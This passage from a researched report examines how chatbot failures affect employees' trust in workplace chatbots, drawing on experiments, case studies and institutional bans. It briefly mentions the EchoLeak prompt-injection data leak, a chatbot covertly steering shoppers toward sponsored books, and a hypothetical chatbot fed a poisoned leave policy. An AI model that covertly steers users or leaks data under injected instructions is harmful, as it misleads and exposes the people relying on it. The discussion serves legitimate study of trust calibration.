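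Longoni and colleagues regard this spillover as a mistake, because government agencies get their systems from different suppliers. With staff chatbots, whether it is a mistake depends on the fault. Prompt injection exploits a weakness that language models share, so an employee who has read about EchoLeak has good reason to be wary of any assistant that reads outside email. Bias can also recur in every product built on the same model. But a weak password, such as "123456" on a recruitment system, is a fault in that system alone and gives employees no reason to doubt another company's leave chatbot.

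Human oversight also removed the effect. When participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, they rated the chance of a mistake at 4.30, about the same as for a person working alone. An employer might restore confidence in a chatbot by announcing that HR reviews its answers, but the announcement could reassure staff even if the reviewers rarely caught a mistake.

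### From opinions to behaviour

In three studies, Longoni and colleagues asked people whether they would still apply for a service. In one, parents and pregnant women read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated family benefits. On a scale where 7 meant they were unlikely to apply, they averaged 3.97 after the algorithm's failure and 2.93 after the person's. These are stated intentions, and a family that needs the money may apply anyway.

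In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) recorded actual use of Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real examples of useless answers. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make, while others saw stranger ones. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, telling them where in the car to install one seems a more plausible mistake than giving them advice on baby food.

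Afterwards, participants chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the stranger mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. The researchers used IP addresses to check later visits to Dewey and found that 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had visited. Those are only about six and 15 people, so the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

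This experiment shows that people judge a chatbot by how odd its mistakes look. An employee who asks about parental leave and gets the canteen menu may give up on the chatbot, while one who gets an outdated leave figure may keep using it, although the outdated figure could do them far more harm. Because everyone in the experiment saw mistakes, it doesn't show how much a mistake reduces use compared with a good answer.

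People can also think worse of AI without wanting it less. Bursztyn, Imas and Jiménez-Durán (2025) told parents about possible harms from unstructured use of AI. The parents' opinion of AI fell and their support for banning it in schools rose, but their own demand for it did not change. The researchers attribute this to social pressure. Similarly, an employee might support a ban on a workplace chatbot but keep using it because their colleagues do.

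No experiment appears to have shown employees a biased, offensive or insecure answer from a workplace chatbot and then measured whether they used it again. Reactions to bias may be milder than an employer would expect. Both Manoli and colleagues and Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. But less outrage does not mean more use, and a woman who learns that a chatbot advised her to ask for lower pay than it suggested to a man has a personal reason to stop trusting it.

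### Why staff tolerated a flawed chatbot

Gkinko and Elbanna's study of a financial company's chatbot is better evidence of how employees behave at work. The researchers encouraged users to share their screens during interviews, which let them watch the chatbot in use. They also read project documents and internal announcements. They grouped the emotions that users described into four categories:

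| Category | What users described |
|---|---|
| Connection | Sympathy for the chatbot and a readiness to forgive it |
| Contentment | Convenience, and relief at not having to ask colleagues |
| Amusement | Curiosity, hope that it would improve, and playing with it |
| Frustration | Annoyance at slow or irrelevant answers |

Many users felt several of these emotions at once, and the researchers conclude that the pleasant ones helped them put up with the frustration. The chatbot's design also encouraged patience. It displayed messages such as "I am learning" and invited users to teach it, so some kept using it because they believed this would improve it. It also passed unsolved problems to the helpdesk, so a failed conversation was not a complete waste of time. New staff liked being able to ask basic questions without embarrassment.

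The few who gave up tended to judge the chatbot on a single point, such as whether it solved their problem or matched their high expectations of AI. One stopped after the first attempt. This fits the research that Lucas and colleagues review, which suggests that people often assume a machine is perfect until they see it make a mistake. The machine can regain trust by performing well, but people no longer assume it is perfect. By contrast, one patient user told Gkinko and Elbanna, "My expectations were not very high". Today's chatbots write much more fluently, so employees may expect more of them and be less forgiving.

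Some users kept using the chatbot unwillingly because they believed they had to go through it to reach the helpdesk, and they resented this. One user had occasionally left a problem unreported because they could find no way around the chatbot. A usage log would count the resentful users as active and would not record the unreported problems.

A later paper, *Designing Trust* (Gkinko and Elbanna, 2023), distinguishes emotional, cognitive and organisational trust. These are, roughly, feeling comfortable with a chatbot, thinking it competent, and having confidence in the organisation behind it. A chatbot that gave an employee the wrong leave figure would mainly damage cognitive trust. A manager who read employees' private conversations with the chatbot would damage organisational trust, even if its answers were accurate.

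This research covers one company, and its interviewees had agreed to take part. They were mostly reacting to unhelpful answers about IT, not to leaks or bias. *Emotions as Drivers for Conversational AI use in the Workplace* (Elbanna and Gkinko, 2024) reports that the company later extended the chatbot to tasks such as booking holidays, where mistakes could have worse consequences for staff.

Research on newer workplace chatbots has found more serious doubts. *Enhancing Trust in LLM Chatbots for Workplace Support through User Experience Design* combined interviews with surveys and found that invented answers and worries about data privacy reduced users' trust. Msosa (2026), in *Unravelling the dynamics of privacy, security, and trust in AI-powered self-service chatbots*, reviews 54 studies, mostly of shopping and customer service, and also identifies privacy as a main reason for resistance.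 But one survey in the review found that privacy concerns had no significant effect on satisfaction. Employees also have fewer alternatives than shoppers, because they usually have only one HR department.

### Organisations that ban chatbots

An employer can also decide whether its staff may use a chatbot. In June 2023 the US House of Representatives banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed only limited use of the paid one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). It banned Microsoft Copilot in March 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) reports that the House removed and blocked it on all its Windows devices. The House's chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, cited "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", as quoted in Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios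 reports* (2024), but did not report a leak.

The House changed course in September 2025. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House would offer up to 6,000 Copilot licences for a year, with "heightened legal and data protections". House technical staff had started testing in June, the same month Microsoft and Aim disclosed EchoLeak.

The House banned Copilot because it might leak data, then adopted it after researchers had demonstrated such a leak. These decisions may be consistent. Microsoft had fixed the flaw, EchoLeak, by then, and the House had originally objected to where its data went, which a contract and technical controls can address. The case suggests that an organisation may still adopt a chatbot after a security flaw is publicised if it is satisfied with the terms.

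The European Parliament took a similar precaution in February 2026, disabling built-in AI features on the work devices of lawmakers and their staff. Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* quotes an internal email explaining that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could handle itself. The Parliament was still assessing how much data reached the providers. It would not tell Politico which features it had disabled, but The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) mentions writing assistants. OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) notes that nobody had reported any actual harm.

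These decisions are poor evidence of how failures affect employees' willingness to use chatbots. Administrators made them because of how the products handled data, and staff who lost access may have wanted to keep it. The US government's brief hesitation over Grok after its antisemitic posts is a better example of a visible failure delaying adoption, although that was also a decision by officials.

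A ban could also cause more data to leak, because staff may turn to tools that the organisation has not checked. An employee whose work laptop blocks Copilot can still paste a confidential report into a chatbot on their own phone. The employer then has no contract with the chatbot's provider and no log of what was shared.

General usage surveys make it hard to tell how often this happens. Gallup's August 2026 figures, for example, don't separate approved tools from unapproved ones. The survey of European ChatGPT users described earlier found that people with stronger privacy concerns used it less, so a ban may mainly restrain employees who were already careful, while careless ones find a way around it.

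### Avoiding a sound tool and trusting a corrupted one

Lucas and colleagues call trust "calibrated" when it matches how trustworthy a system is. Employees whose trust is poorly calibrated may avoid a useful chatbot after an embarrassing mistake, or rely on a corrupted one because nothing looks wrong.

Suppose two firms' chatbots each answer 1,000 questions a month. The first gives absurd answers to 20 of them, such as the canteen menu, which wastes a few minutes of each person's time and draws 20 complaints. The second relies on a poisoned policy page and tells all 60 people who ask about parental leave that they get six weeks instead of twenty-six. Those 60 people could miss months of leave, but nobody complains until somebody checks the policy. If the firms judged their chatbots by complaints or by how much staff used them, they would replace the first and keep the second.

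The evidence covers avoidance better than over-reliance, although most of it concerns opinions and intentions. Avoidance is easier to study because researchers can show people a failure and ask what they think. People don't react to a failure they haven't noticed, so to study over-reliance, researchers have to set up a task in which relying on the system leads to a measurable mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied over-reliance in a laboratory experiment. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result after each one. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best strategy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. But when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with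 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

This is a warning about friendly design, which users often want. Participants in the study of newer workplace chatbots asked for more human-like conversation, and the financial company's staff forgave their chatbot partly because of its personality. Features that keep people from abandoning a useful chatbot after one mistake may also lead them to trust it with questions it answers badly. However, the laboratory experiment had only 117 participants, and its AI had uneven abilities but nobody had corrupted it.

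Skilled workers make this kind of mistake too. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse overall when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. The closest evidence on deliberate manipulation is the shopping experiment described earlier, in which a chatbot steered people towards sponsored books and only about a fifth of them reported noticing any bias. Neither experiment involved employees asking their own firm's chatbot about something that affected their pay or leave.

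Researchers could safely test how chatbot failures affect employees' willingness to use chatbots. They could give employees an invented company's handbook and chatbot, plant one false leave policy in the chatbot's knowledge base for half of them, and ask everyone to plan a period of leave. To measure how many checked the chatbot's answer, they could record who opened the handbook before choosing a return date. They could then show some participants an absurd answer to a different question and see whether those participants checked more often afterwards or stopped using the chatbot.
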